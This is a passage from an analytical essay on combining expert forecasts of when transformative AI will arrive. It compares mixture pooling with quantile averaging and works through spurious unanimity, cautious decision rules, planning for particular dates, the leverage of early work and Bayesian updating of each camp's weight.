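People can also agree on a choice but disagree on the reasons for it. Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. In Mongin's example, everyone in a small country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some hope that foreign goods and people will sweep away the old way of life, while others expect the bridge to bring a few conveniences and leave that way of life alone. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outsider no reason for or against building the bridge.

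Agreement about AI can be spurious even when everyone has the same aims. Suppose an option costs 60 and pays 100 if AI arrives before 2034 or after 2046. The short camp expects a payoff of 93, almost all of it from early arrival. The long camp expects 75, of which 73 comes from late arrival. Both would buy the option, and so would a planner who used the mixture, under which the expected payoff is 84. A planner who used the quantile average would reject it, because the expected payoff would be only 24.

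A planner can use the camps' agreement even though their reasons are incompatible. The option has a 93% chance of paying if the short camp's forecast is right and a 75% chance if the long camp's is, so the planner only needs to know that one of them is roughly right. If both are wrong by ten years and AI arrives in 2041, the option pays nothing. The unanimity condition is therefore more convincing when the camps hold rival theories than when their disagreement is mostly error.

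The camps' shared refusal of the 2036–2046 programme is spurious in the same way. The short camp refuses because it expects AI before the decade starts, and the long camp mainly because it expects AI after the decade ends. Mongin considers a narrower principle that requires following a unanimous preference only when people agree on both the probabilities and the values. That principle would let the planner buy the programme, but the planner would still need some evidence that AI will arrive in the middle decade.

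Some weaker conditions also allow for spurious agreement. *Disagreement Aversion* (Bommier, Fabre and colleagues, 2022) describes a chief executive who asks two experts about a project that could gain 10, lose 10 or break even. One expert is certain that it will break even, while the other gives a gain and a loss a 50% chance each. Both therefore put its expected value at zero, but a cautious executive might still prefer to do nothing because the experts disagree about the risk.

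Bommier and colleagues suggest respecting unanimity when every expert thinks one option has at least as good a chance as the other of reaching every level of payoff. The quantile average fails even this condition. Suppose the planner must spend 40 on either the 2036–2046 programme or a raffle ticket that everyone agrees has a 30% chance of paying 100. Both camps think the ticket is more likely than the programme to pay 100, but a planner who used the quantile average would choose the programme, because that average gives it a 68% chance of paying.

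The condition that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose also rules out the quantile average. If an option pays when AI arrives before about May 2032 or after about November 2045, both camps put the chance of a payout at 75%, and so does the mixture. Under the quantile average, the chance is 21%. But a critic could call this agreement spurious too, since one camp's 75% comes mainly from early arrival and the other's mainly from late arrival. Hill considers it a weakness of mixtures that they automatically preserve such agreements.

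### What if both camps are overconfident?

Someone who believes in the middle dates could reply that both camps are overconfident, so their shared rejection of the programme should carry little weight. We can test this by widening each camp's forecast around the same centre. The short camp's probability for 2036–2046 rises to a maximum of about 24% at a standard deviation of 9.5 years, then falls as the forecast spreads over more of the other dates. By symmetry, the long camp has the same maximum, and its forecast is already very close to it.

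Overconfidence alone therefore can't make the programme worth 40 unless the camps' central dates are also wrong. Under the broad hump, which treats the whole gap as error, the decade has a 35% chance, so a planner who used it would also refuse to pay 40. That planner would buy the programme for 30, against the advice of both camps, which seems reasonable for someone who thinks both have the date wrong. The programme is worth more under the quantile average only because that forecast is narrower, which makes it a strange choice for someone worried about overconfidence.

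A planner who combines evidence that forecasters hold separately might also have good reason to reject a view they all share. Mongin gives the example of an urn that contains mostly black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back, then say whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who drew a white ball expects the other person to have drawn a black one, and so says odd. If both say odd, an observer can work out that both drew white balls and the total is even. Averaging their probabilities would wrongly favor odd.

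The same thing could happen with dates. Suppose two forecasters start with a 40% chance that AI arrives before 2036, 20% for 2036–2046 and 40% for later. One then finds conclusive evidence that it will arrive by 2046, and the other that it won't arrive before 2036. Each now gives the middle decade a 33% chance and would refuse to pay 40 for the programme. Someone with both pieces of evidence would know that AI will arrive in that decade and should buy the programme.

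The two-camp example looks different, because the short camp's evidence seems to count against the middle decade as well as later dates. If the two camps' evidence were independent and the prior flat, multiplying their densities would give 2036–2046 only about a 2% chance. Mongin also points out that the urn problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers and reconsider. Many AI forecasters publish their arguments and read their opponents', so probably less of their evidence is private than in the urn problem.

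### An agreement that averaging destroys

The mixture can also override some kinds of agreement. Hill describes two members of a central bank committee considering a rise in interest rates. Laura, a labour market specialist, gives a 90% chance that the rise will do little harm to jobs and a 10% chance that it will do little harm to property. Ray, a property specialist, gives 10% and 90% respectively. Both consider the outcomes independent, so each gives a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the rise will do little harm to either sector.

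An equal mixture gives jobs a 50% chance of escaping harm, property a 50% chance, and both together a 9% chance. If the outcomes were independent, the chance for both would be 25%. Under the mixture, learning that jobs have escaped harm lowers the chance for property from 50% to 18%. The news raises the probability that Laura is right from 50% to 90%, and Laura expects property to suffer. This inference makes sense if one of them is right about everything, but less sense if Laura knows more about jobs and Ray knows more about property.

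The lost independence can change decisions. Suppose a project costs 50 and pays 100 if property escapes harm. Laura would refuse it and Ray would buy it whatever the employment figures showed, so neither would pay to see the figures first. But under the mixture, property has an 82% chance of escaping harm if jobs have suffered. A planner using the mixture could wait for the figures and buy the project only if jobs have suffered. The expected gain would be 32 half the time, so the planner would pay up to 16 to see the figures.

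This doesn't contradict the proof, which compares fixed plans. Laura thinks never buying is better than waiting for the figures, and Ray thinks always buying is better, but they don't both prefer any single plan to waiting.

AI forecasters could face the same problem if the camps also disagreed about next year's economic growth. Even if both camps thought growth was independent of AI's arrival date, the growth figures would change the mixture's forecast of the date. Multiplying the experts' probabilities would preserve independence in Hill's example, but it violates the unanimity condition for some other options.

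### Acting on both forecasts

A planner can also keep both camps' forecasts as a set and prefer one option to another only if both forecasts favour it. Hill traces this rule to the economist Truman Bewley. Adding mixtures of the two forecasts to the set wouldn't change the planner's preferences, because any mixture favours an option that both camps favour. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) allows only weighted averages of the individuals' forecasts in the group's set, so a planner who follows it would leave out the quantile average. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reports a similar result under a weaker version of unanimity.

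If the forecasts favour different options, the planner needs another rule. Under the worst-case rule, the planner chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the forecasts is highest. Under minimax regret, the planner instead chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret under a forecast is how far its expected value falls below that of the best option under that forecast. If both camps prefer one option to another, the preferred option has less regret under both forecasts, so minimax regret satisfies the unanimity condition.

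For example, suppose an early programme pays 100 if AI arrives before 2036, and a late programme pays 100 if AI arrives after 2046. Each costs 35. The table shows each option's expected profit and largest regret.

| Option | Short camp | Long camp | Mixture | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither programme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| Early only | 64 | −32 | 16 | 70 |
| Late only | −35 | 38 | 2 | 99 |
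| Both programmes | 29 | 6 | 18 | 35 |

If the planner can afford both programmes, the mixture, minimax regret and the worst-case rule all recommend buying both. The quantile average recommends buying neither, although both camps would rather buy both than neither.

The cautious rules have drawbacks, which appear when the planner's options change. If the budget covers only one programme, minimax regret recommends buying neither, because the largest regret from doing so is 64, compared with 70 for the early programme and 99 for the late one. If the late programme is no longer for sale, the largest regret from buying the early programme falls to 32, because the long camp's best option is now to buy nothing. Minimax regret then recommends the early programme, so removing an option that the planner wasn't going to choose has changed the decision. A planner who used the mixture would buy the early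 programme in both cases.

The worst-case rule has a different problem. If two departments each applied it to a different programme, both would refuse, because for each programme, one camp expects a loss. The organisation would end up with neither, although each camp would prefer to have both.

A planner also has to decide which forecasts belong in the set. A planner who thought the camps' disagreement might be error could add the broad hump, under which buying both programmes loses about 5. The planner would then buy neither under the worst-case rule, but would still buy both under minimax regret.

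Hill proposes using a larger set of forecasts when more is at stake. A planner might use a single pooled forecast for a small purchase but require a major programme to do well under a wide range of forecasts. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, cautiously recommends mixtures for combining experts' opinions, but adapts a confidence-based approach like Hill's for decisions about hurricane insurance. Caution can still mean spending more. *Ambiguous Aggregation of Expert Opinions* analyses a survey of solar energy experts and suggests that more aggressive investment in research would probably be worthwhile even after allowing for their disagreement.

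## How does the choice change plans for particular dates?

Different plans depend on different features of a forecast. A project that must finish before AI arrives depends on the probability that AI will not have arrived by the project's completion date. A measure that works for only a few years depends on the probability that AI will arrive in those years. Someone who has to aim at a single date also needs to know how bad it would be to aim too early or too late. In the two-camp example, the mixture and the quantile average agree on some of these features but differ widely on others.

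### Projects that must finish first

Suppose a project pays 100 if it finishes before AI arrives and nothing otherwise. Its expected payoff is 100 times the survival probability at its completion date. Other projects, such as a training scheme, might pay a steady amount every year from completion until AI arrives. For those we need the expected number of useful years, which is the area under the survival curve after the completion date T:

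expected useful years = ∫ S(t) dt, from T onwards.

| Completion date | Survival, mixture | Survival, quantile average | Useful years, mixture | Useful years, quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 84% | 99% | 11.2 | 11.0 |
| 2036 | 49% | 84% | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| 2046 | 37% | 16% | 3.1 | 0.4 |

If each all-or-nothing project costs 60, a planner would fund the 2030 project under either pool, the 2036 project only under the quantile average, and the 2046 project under neither. If each costs 30, the planner would fund the 2030 and 2036 projects under either pool and the 2046 project only under the mixture. The two survival curves cross in late 2041, so projects that finish before then look safer under the quantile average and later ones look safer under the mixture.

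The comparison changes for projects that produce benefits every year until AI arrives. For a project due in 2036, the mixture gives a much lower probability than the quantile average that AI will arrive after completion, but it gives two more expected useful years. The two pools have the same mean, so a project that started producing benefits in 2026 would have about 15 expected useful years under both. But the mixture spreads its probability more widely, and very late arrivals add many useful years, while very early ones can't reduce the number below zero. The mixture therefore gives at least as many expected useful years for any completion date.

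So someone deciding whether to start a ten-year project needs to consider how its benefits depend on when AI arrives, as well as whether it will finish in time. The mixture is the more discouraging forecast if the project's value depends entirely on finishing before AI arrives, but the more encouraging one if the benefits keep building up until then.

### Measures that work for only a few years

The value of a short-lived measure, such as a temporary emergency team, depends on the probability that AI arrives while it is in place. The mixture gives a 35% chance of arrival in 2029–2033 and 5% in 2039–2043, while the quantile average gives 5% and 31%. If a four-year team costs 20 and is worth 100 if AI arrives during its term, a planner would hire only the 2029–2033 team under the mixture and only the 2039–2043 team under the quantile average. The same reasoning applies over a longer period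 to the ten-year programme for 2036–2046 that both camps would refuse.

For some windows the choice hardly matters. The two pools give a 10% and a 9% chance of arrival in 2047–2051, because the quantile average's density is falling in those years while the mixture's is rising to its late peak.

### Aiming at a single date

Sometimes a planner has to pick one date, such as the deadline for a new safety standard. The best choice depends on how the size of the error affects the harm it does. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) explains that the mean is best if the harm grows with the square of the error, the median if it grows in proportion to the error, and the highest peak if all errors are equally harmful.

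A year of being unready after AI arrives can also be worse than a year of being ready too early. Suppose it is four times as bad. Moving the target a year later then avoids 1 unit of harm if AI arrives after the target and adds 4 units if AI arrives before it. The expected harm avoided equals the expected harm added when AI has a 20% chance of arriving before the target, so the planner should aim for the forecast's 20% quantile.

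| Cost of missing | Best target | Mixture | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the miss | Mean | 2041 | 2041 |
| Proportional to the miss | Median | 2035 | 2041 |
| Four times worse to be late | 20% quantile | 2030 | 2037 |
| Four times worse to be early | 80% quantile | 2053 | 2045 |
| Only a near-exact hit counts | Highest peak | 2031 | 2041 |

The agreement in the top row is a bit misleading. The mixture gives only a 2% chance that AI arrives within a year of 2041, compared with 16% for the quantile average. Someone who believes the mixture should plan for 2041 only if missing by 20 years is four times as bad as missing by ten. That seems unusual, because most preparations become useless at some point, and after that a larger miss does no further harm.

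Using the highest peak also has a problem, because a narrow forecast can produce it with very little weight. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) uses a mixture of two normal curves in which the narrower curve has only a quarter of the weight but produces the highest peak. In the two-camp example, the highest peak stays at 2031 until the short camp's weight falls below about 19%. A planner who uses the highest peak would therefore aim at 2031 even if they thought the long camp was four times as likely to be right.

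*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a forecaster who always gives the same number can outscore a well-informed one when nobody specifies the error measure in advance. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew how the price was generated and always reported the true mean, a second always said 5, and a third always said 0.05. The informed forecaster had the smallest squared error, but the third had a slightly smaller absolute error, and the second had the smallest error relative to the forecast. When the informed forecaster knew the measure in advance and reported the number suited to it, they did at least as well as both rivals on every measure.

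The same confusion affects AI forecasts. If a journalist asks three people whose forecasts all match the mixture exactly for their "best guess", one could correctly answer 2031, another 2035 and another 2041.

### Why the median is fragile

The median is the usual headline figure, but it is unstable when forecasters split into two camps. If the short camp's weight falls from 60% to 40%, the mixture's median moves from 2032.9 to 2043.3, while the quantile average's median moves from 2039 to 2043.

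To see how fast the mixture's median m moves, write w for the short camp's weight, F₁ and F₂ for the two camps' cumulative curves and f for the mixture's density. By definition wF₁(m) + (1 − w)F₂(m) = ½, and differentiating gives

dm/dw = −(F₁(m) − F₂(m))/f(m).

How far the pooled median moves when the weights change depends on the gap between the two camps' probabilities that AI will have arrived by that date, divided by the pooled density there. In the trough, the short camp is almost sure that AI will have arrived and the long camp is almost sure that it won't have, so the gap is close to one and the density is tiny. At equal weights, each percentage point of weight moves the median by about 0.6 years. When the short camp's weight is 48%, the median is in the deepest part of the trough and each point moves it by 1.4 years. With the quantile average, each point always moves the median by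 0.2 years.

The formula for how much a single observation can move a median also divides by this density, as in *Robust location estimation with missing data* (2010). A median resists a few extreme values, but when data fall into two clusters, a slight change in probability, perhaps just from sampling, can move it from one cluster to the other. *Approximating the Distribution of the Median and other Robust Estimators* (2016) describes such a case and recommends reporting a distribution of possible medians instead of a single one.

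Sampling alone could easily produce such a change in a survey about AI. Suppose a survey picks 100 forecasters at random from a population split evenly between the camps. In nearly three quarters of such surveys, the short camp would make up between 45% and 55% of the sample. Over that range, the mixture's median varies from 2033.5 to 2040.3, so two surveys of the same population in the same week could report medians nearly seven years apart. The quantile average's median varies only from 2040 to 2042.

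The quantile average's median is steady because it is a weighted average of the camps' own medians. It would be just as steady if AI were certain not to arrive near that date, so this steadiness doesn't make the quantile average a better forecast.

### What a headline year leaves out

In a two-peaked mixture, the headline date can move from 2033 to 2043 when perhaps only a fifth of the weight shifts from the earlier camp to the later one, even if the forecasts within each camp stay the same. A reader who sees that change would naturally think that forecasters had received bad news about AI progress.

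Sometimes forecasters do change their minds. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Their main reasons were better results from newly tested models and a faster estimated trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had assigned a probability of under 4% to the pace of AI-driven acceleration that they now inferred. But a reader who sees only a single forecast year can't tell whether forecasters have changed their minds or the mix of forecasters has shifted.

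Readers can also mistake a forecast's most likely year for a year by which AI will probably have arrived. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to their scenario *AI 2027* that November, explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Many people had taken the title as a prediction. The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord discusses in *Broad Timelines* peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

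A few probabilities would make a more useful headline than a single year. For the equal mixture, the headline could be that AI has about a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 37% chance of arriving after 2046. If the short camp's weight fell to 45%, those figures would change to 45% and 40%, but the median would jump by five years.

### Ord's case for planning across the whole range

Ord argues that when experts persistently disagree, people should hold a broad forecast rather than join a camp. To be confident in a narrow range of dates, a person would have to think it very unlikely that they had missed something that equally well-informed people on the other side had seen. Ord says in passing that we "could do a lot worse" than a mixture of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, but doesn't compare the mixture with averaging dates. Still, the planning argument fits the mixture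 better, because it depends on treating each expert's dates as real possibilities.

Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term to show what a single date leaves out. The table compares this breakdown with the two pools from the two-camp example and treats each term as starting on January 1.

| Presidential term | Kokotajlo, as Ord reports | Mixture | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
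| Up to 2029 | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| 2029–2033 | 35% | 35% | 5% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| After 2037 | 24% | 48% | 79% |

In Kokotajlo's forecast, the next term is the most likely one for AI to arrive, but a government that planned only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Ord warns against picking whichever date is convenient because the experts can't rule it out. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't clear until there is only time for a rushed response.

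The specific numbers are already out of date. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of arrival before 2028 alone above the 28% that Ord reported in March for the whole current term, although the two milestones are worded slightly differently.

Ord also thinks people abandon slow projects too quickly. Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell to a publisher, write, print and have an effect. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI could not interrupt it. That 20% loss is often smaller than the difference in value between someone's best project and their second best. Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI's arrival.

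In the two-camp example, a book that takes effect in 2032 keeps 65% of its value under the mixture and 96% under the quantile average. Slow projects can therefore be justified without a second peak. A planner who used the quantile average would hardly discount them, and would be badly unprepared if the short camp turned out to be right. The discount depends much more on the chance of early arrival than on the number of peaks. If there is a 35–65% chance that AI makes the book irrelevant before 2028, the book keeps at most 65% of its value and perhaps less than 35%.

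Some slow projects make up for this by compounding. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined in the 17 years since, and a three-year plan would have missed most of the benefit. Ord wants the people working on AI's risks to put more of their collective effort into projects of this kind, such as new research fields and organisations. By contrast, Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for early arrival.

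### The leverage objection

A plan's value depends on both how likely each arrival date is and how much good the plan would do if AI arrived then. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that work does more good if AI arrives soon, and the blog Multiplier summarizes the case in two points. Few people are working on the problem now, whereas governments and others will probably have joined in before a late arrival. Work on early arrival is also easier to aim, because we can guess which companies, techniques and politicians will matter. On this view, most people should concentrate on early arrival even if late arrival is more likely.

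Multiplier tests the argument on someone considering a two-year master's degree in 2027 and 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 through 2036. If the median forecast is the end of 2033 and AI arrives exactly then, the two options are equal, because five years at 1.4 times the effect match seven years of ordinary work. Using the whole distribution of arrival dates instead of the median makes the degree slightly better.

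The next step is to weight each period by its share of the important decisions about AI. Greenblatt roughly estimates that 15% fall before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Someone who skips the degree is at work for the first 60%. Someone who takes it misses the first 15% but is 1.4 times as effective for the next 45%, which counts as 63%, so the degree still comes out ahead.

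To account for leverage, *Multiplier* counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. After rescaling, skipping the degree is worth 87% and taking it 61%. Skipping is better if work before 2029 counts more than 1.2 times as heavily as work in 2029–2036. A small difference in payoffs therefore reverses a choice that switching from a median to a full distribution had barely affected. The multiplier of three is poorly supported, since *Multiplier* adapted it from a survey about a different question and says it could be totally wrong.

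Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from two months before Ord's essay, gives reasons to doubt that early work has such an advantage. A later arrival leaves more time for money, staff and knowledge to grow. By the note's estimate, the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate resources would be two to six times larger after eight years. Funders may also have longer to pay for AI systems to do safety research. However, more people will be competing for the best opportunities, and today's researchers may have less influence over whoever leads by then.

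Forethought adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Its two contributors separately estimated how valuable that future would be if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. One valued the future after a 2035 arrival 29% more than the future after a 2027 arrival, and the other valued it 54% more. So a person should focus on a 2027 arrival only if they could reduce the risk of takeover by that much more than they could for a 2035 arrival. Forethought finds this plausible for experienced researchers who can start immediately, but thinks funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. People trying to improve the future in other ways should probably plan for arrivals more than ten years away.

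These estimates are fragile too, and Forethought says the ranking could have been reversed if it had done the exercise on another day. But they count against a general rule that everyone should focus on early arrival. Ord accepts that safety work is more neglected now and that this can outweigh the risk of finishing too late, but he still expects some slow projects to be the better choice.

### Splitting the effort or aiming at the middle

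In the two-camp example, suppose someone must prepare for AI to arrive in one of three periods: before 2036, 2036–2046 or after 2046. The mixture gives these periods probabilities of 51%, 12% and 37%, while the quantile average gives them 16%, 68% and 16%. If preparing for the right period is equally valuable in all three cases, the best choice is the early period under the mixture and the middle one under the quantile average.

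The choice of pool still affects this decision if early work does three times as much good as the rest. If early work does more than 4.3 times as much good, the early period is best under both pools. Under the mixture, a smaller difference is enough to switch the choice to the late period, which becomes best if late work does more than 1.4 times as much good as early work.

The choice also depends on how long a preparation stays useful. The table gives the chance that AI arrives close enough to a preparation's target date for the preparation to help.

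| | Aimed at 2031 | Aimed at 2041 | Aimed at 2051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, useful within 5 years | 51% | 12% | 23% |
| Mixture, useful within 15 years | 63% | 86% | 47% |
| Quantile average, useful within 5 years | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Quantile average, useful within 15 years | 84% | 99.7% | 84% |

Under the mixture, whether to target the years between the two peaks depends on how long preparations stay useful. If they help only when AI arrives within five years of the target date, spending half the budget on 2031 and half on 2051 gives a 74% chance that at least half the money helps, while spending it all on 2041 gives a 12% chance. If they help when AI arrives within 15 years of the target date, aiming at 2041 is best, because one preparation covers most of both camps' dates.

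The split isn't the best choice for someone who cares only about expected value and gets the same return on every pound. For five-year preparations, that person should put everything on 2031. Splitting makes sense if returns diminish, as they usually do once the best staff and projects have funding. Suppose each doubling of the money spent on a period adds the same amount of value if AI arrives in that period. If period i has probability pᵢ and leverage vᵢ, the best share of the budget for it is

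pᵢvᵢ / (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃).

| Share of the budget | Before 2036 | 2036–2046 | After 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, equal leverage | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| Quantile average, equal leverage | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| Mixture, leverage of 3, 1 and ⅓ | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| Quantile average, leverage of 3, 1 and ⅓ | 39% | 56% | 4% |

With equal leverage, the mixture produces the kind of portfolio Ord recommends, with a large share for early arrival and a substantial share for slow projects that produce results late. Multipliers like those in the master's degree example shrink the late share from 37% to 7%, a bigger change than switching to the quantile average would make. But even with those multipliers, a planner would spend 7% of the budget on the middle period under the mixture and 56% under the quantile average.

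An individual can specialise more than a funder with a large budget, because one person's work has little effect on the returns to everyone else's. The funder needs to settle both the shape of the forecast and the leverage of each period before dividing the budget.

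## How should the pooled forecast change if AI has not arrived?

Every year that passes without AI is evidence about which camp is right. In the two-camp example, the short camp gives less than a 1% chance that AI won't have arrived by the start of 2036, while the long camp gives 97%. If it hasn't arrived by then, someone who uses the mixture should give the short camp's forecast almost no weight. The quantile average hardly changes, because averaging dates doesn't treat the camps' forecasts as competing hypotheses.

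### Updating the weights

If AI hasn't arrived by date t, Bayes' rule tells us to multiply each camp's weight by its survival probability at t, then rescale the weights so that they add up to one:

new w₁ = w₁S₁(t) / (w₁S₁(t) + w₂S₂(t)).

For 2036, the short camp's product is 50% × 0.62% = 0.31%, and the long camp's is 50% × 97.0% = 48.5%. They add up to 48.8%, so the short camp's new weight is 0.31/48.8, or 0.6%.

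Each camp's curve changes too. We remove the dates that have passed and scale up what remains so that its total probability is one. We then combine the two new curves using the new weights to get the updated forecast.

| No arrival by | Short camp's weight | Mixture's median | Quantile average's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Starting point) | 50% | 2035.0 | 2041.0 |
| 2029 | 46% | 2039.8 | 2041.1 |
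| 2031 | 33% | 2045.7 | 2041.1 |
| 2033 | 14% | 2049.5 | 2041.3 |
| 2036 | 0.6% | 2051.2 | 2042.0 |
| 2046 | about 0 | 2053.7 | 2048.0 |

If AI has not arrived by 2036, the mixture's median moves 16 years later. The mixture gave this outcome a 49% chance, so the shift doesn't mean it was wrong. The quantile average gave it 84%, so its users learn little from the wait. Someone who attributes the whole gap between the camps to error, and so uses the broad hump, would move their median from 2041 to about 2046.

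Real forecasters who expect AI early would lose their weight in the pool more slowly than the short camp, because many of them give late arrival a higher probability. The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord describes gives a 24% chance of arrival after the start of 2037. If we pool it equally with the median LEAP expert's forecast and AI hasn't arrived by then, Kokotajlo's forecast keeps about a fifth of the weight, whereas the short camp would keep about 0.1%.

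### Does the order matter?

We can pool the forecasts and then remove the dates that have passed, or update each forecast and then pool. For the mixture, the two orders agree if we also update the weights. With S for the mixture's survival probability, the updated density at a later date u is

Σwᵢfᵢ(u)/S(t) = Σ[wᵢSᵢ(t)/S(t)] × [fᵢ(u)/Sᵢ(t)].

The left side is the pooled forecast after updating. On the right, we multiply each camp's updated density by its updated weight. If we updated the camps' densities but left their weights at 50%, the pooled forecast's median in 2036 would be 2038 instead of 2051.

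*Combining Evidence* (Evans and Guo, 2022) shows that the same rule works for any evidence. We multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what we then observed, and rescale the weights to sum to one.

A pooling method is externally Bayesian if it gives the same result whether forecasts are updated before or after pooling. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calls the logarithmic pool the most natural method with this property. If AI has not arrived, the update rules out the dates that have passed and rescales the probabilities of the rest. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), the logarithmic pool gives the same result whether this kind of update comes before or after pooling. According to Evans and Guo, a mixture with fixed weights has the property only if one forecaster has all the weight.

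But a method can pass this test even if its forecast barely reflects the evidence about which camp is right. In the two-camp example, the logarithmic pool's median starts at 2032. If AI hasn't arrived by 2036, the median moves only to 2037, because the short camp's thin tail dominates the product.

The quantile average fails the test because its median depends on whether we pool or update first. If we pool first and then remove the dates before 2036, the median is 2042.0. If we remove those dates from each camp's forecast before pooling, the short camp's median becomes 2036.5 and the long camp's 2051.3, which average to 2043.9.

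The two-year difference is small compared with the effect of changing the weights. If we also cut the short camp's weight to 0.6% before averaging dates, the median is 2051.2, the same as the mixture's. Someone who averages dates has a reason to lower that weight even if their weights measure reliability rather than the chance that a camp is right, because a camp that has missed by at least two and a half of its own standard deviations looks less reliable than it did.

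### When waiting is worth it

A forecast with two peaks shows when we will learn the most about the camps by waiting. In the table, the short camp's weight falls by 32 percentage points between 2029 and 2033 if AI doesn't arrive. It falls by less than one point between 2036 and 2046, because it is already close to zero. A planner should therefore schedule a review for the mid-2030s, when the early peak has passed, rather than for the middle of the trough.

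The late programme costs 35 and pays 100 if AI arrives after 2046. Under the mixture, buying it now has an expected profit of about 2. Suppose the planner could instead wait and buy it in 2036 on the same terms. There is a 49% chance that AI won't have arrived by then, in which case the programme has a 75% chance of paying and an expected profit of 40. Waiting therefore has an expected profit of about 20 today. It adds 18 because there is a 51% chance that AI arrives before 2036, and the planner then avoids spending 35 on a programme that can't pay.

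Under the quantile average, the programme now has a 16% chance of paying off and would have a 19% chance in 2036. The planner wouldn't buy it at either date, so the review is worth nothing.

Waiting usually has drawbacks, such as losing staff or starting too late. If AI hasn't arrived, delaying this purchase by another year saves 35 times the hazard rate, which is the chance that AI arrives that year given that it hasn't already. The saving is nearly 5 in 2031 but about 0.5 in 2037. A planner who loses 1 for each year of delay should therefore wait through the early peak and then buy.

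We can't wait to see which camp is right before preparing for early arrival. If AI arrives in 2031, we will learn that the short camp was right only when it is too late to prepare. Plans for early arrival therefore need earlier evidence, though waiting still helps with plans for late arrival.

Forecasters can help by saying what they expect to see before AI arrives. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says it would have been better if the company had also predicted intermediate steps. Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to update their forecasts quarterly, which would give planners regular review dates.

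### Forecasters who move their dates

Forecasters may change their dates as the years pass. If, in 2036, the camp that expects AI soon moves its date to 2041, it might seem unfair to count the old forecast against it.

Forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given for AGI, though some of the older ones are rough reconstructions.

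| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

During 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved to a date more than three years later. Both medians then moved about a year and a half earlier by April 2026, and moved earlier again in November.

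The reasons they gave were mostly new evidence and corrections to their models, not the mere fact that AI hadn't arrived. In 2022, Lifland shifted to an earlier date after underestimating progress on two benchmarks, and in July 2025 to a later one, partly because of corrections to a model. Forecasts can also change when AI misses an expected step. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) looked back at arguments for very fast progress that year in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. With such progress, AI might already have been able to complete tasks that take people eight hours, with 50% reliability. Progress was instead perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

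The objection is right about how forecasters behave, but it doesn't justify keeping the old forecast. Suppose the short camp's new forecast in 2036 is a normal curve with a mean of 2041 and a standard deviation of 2 years. If we give the short camp half the weight again, the mixture's median is about 2043. If the short camp's weight stays at 0.6%, the median is still 2051. If we reset the weight to half every time, a camp that always expected AI in five years could keep half the weight forever.

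Something in between may be reasonable if the camp can point to a cause of the delay that leaves its theory intact, such as a shortage of chips. But the short camp's curve implies that if AI hasn't arrived by 2036, it will probably arrive within about six months. If the camp already knows it would move its forecast to 2041 at that point, its curve today should give more probability to later dates.

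People can also change camps. Between 2021 and 2025, Lifland moved from a date later than the long camp's mean to one that matches the short camp's mean. If an analyst surveys the same people again after such moves, the new head count already reflects some of the evidence, so cutting one camp's weight as well could count that evidence twice.

### Evidence before AI arrives

The weights can change before either camp's dates have passed. For two camps, the rule for any observation is

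new odds = old odds × (short camp's probability of the observation / long camp's probability of it).

Suppose the short camp gives a 60% chance that AI will pass a certain test next year and the long camp gives 30%. If AI passes, the short camp's weight rises from 50% to 67%. If it fails, the weight falls to 36%. If both camps gave 60%, the result would not be evidence for either camp.

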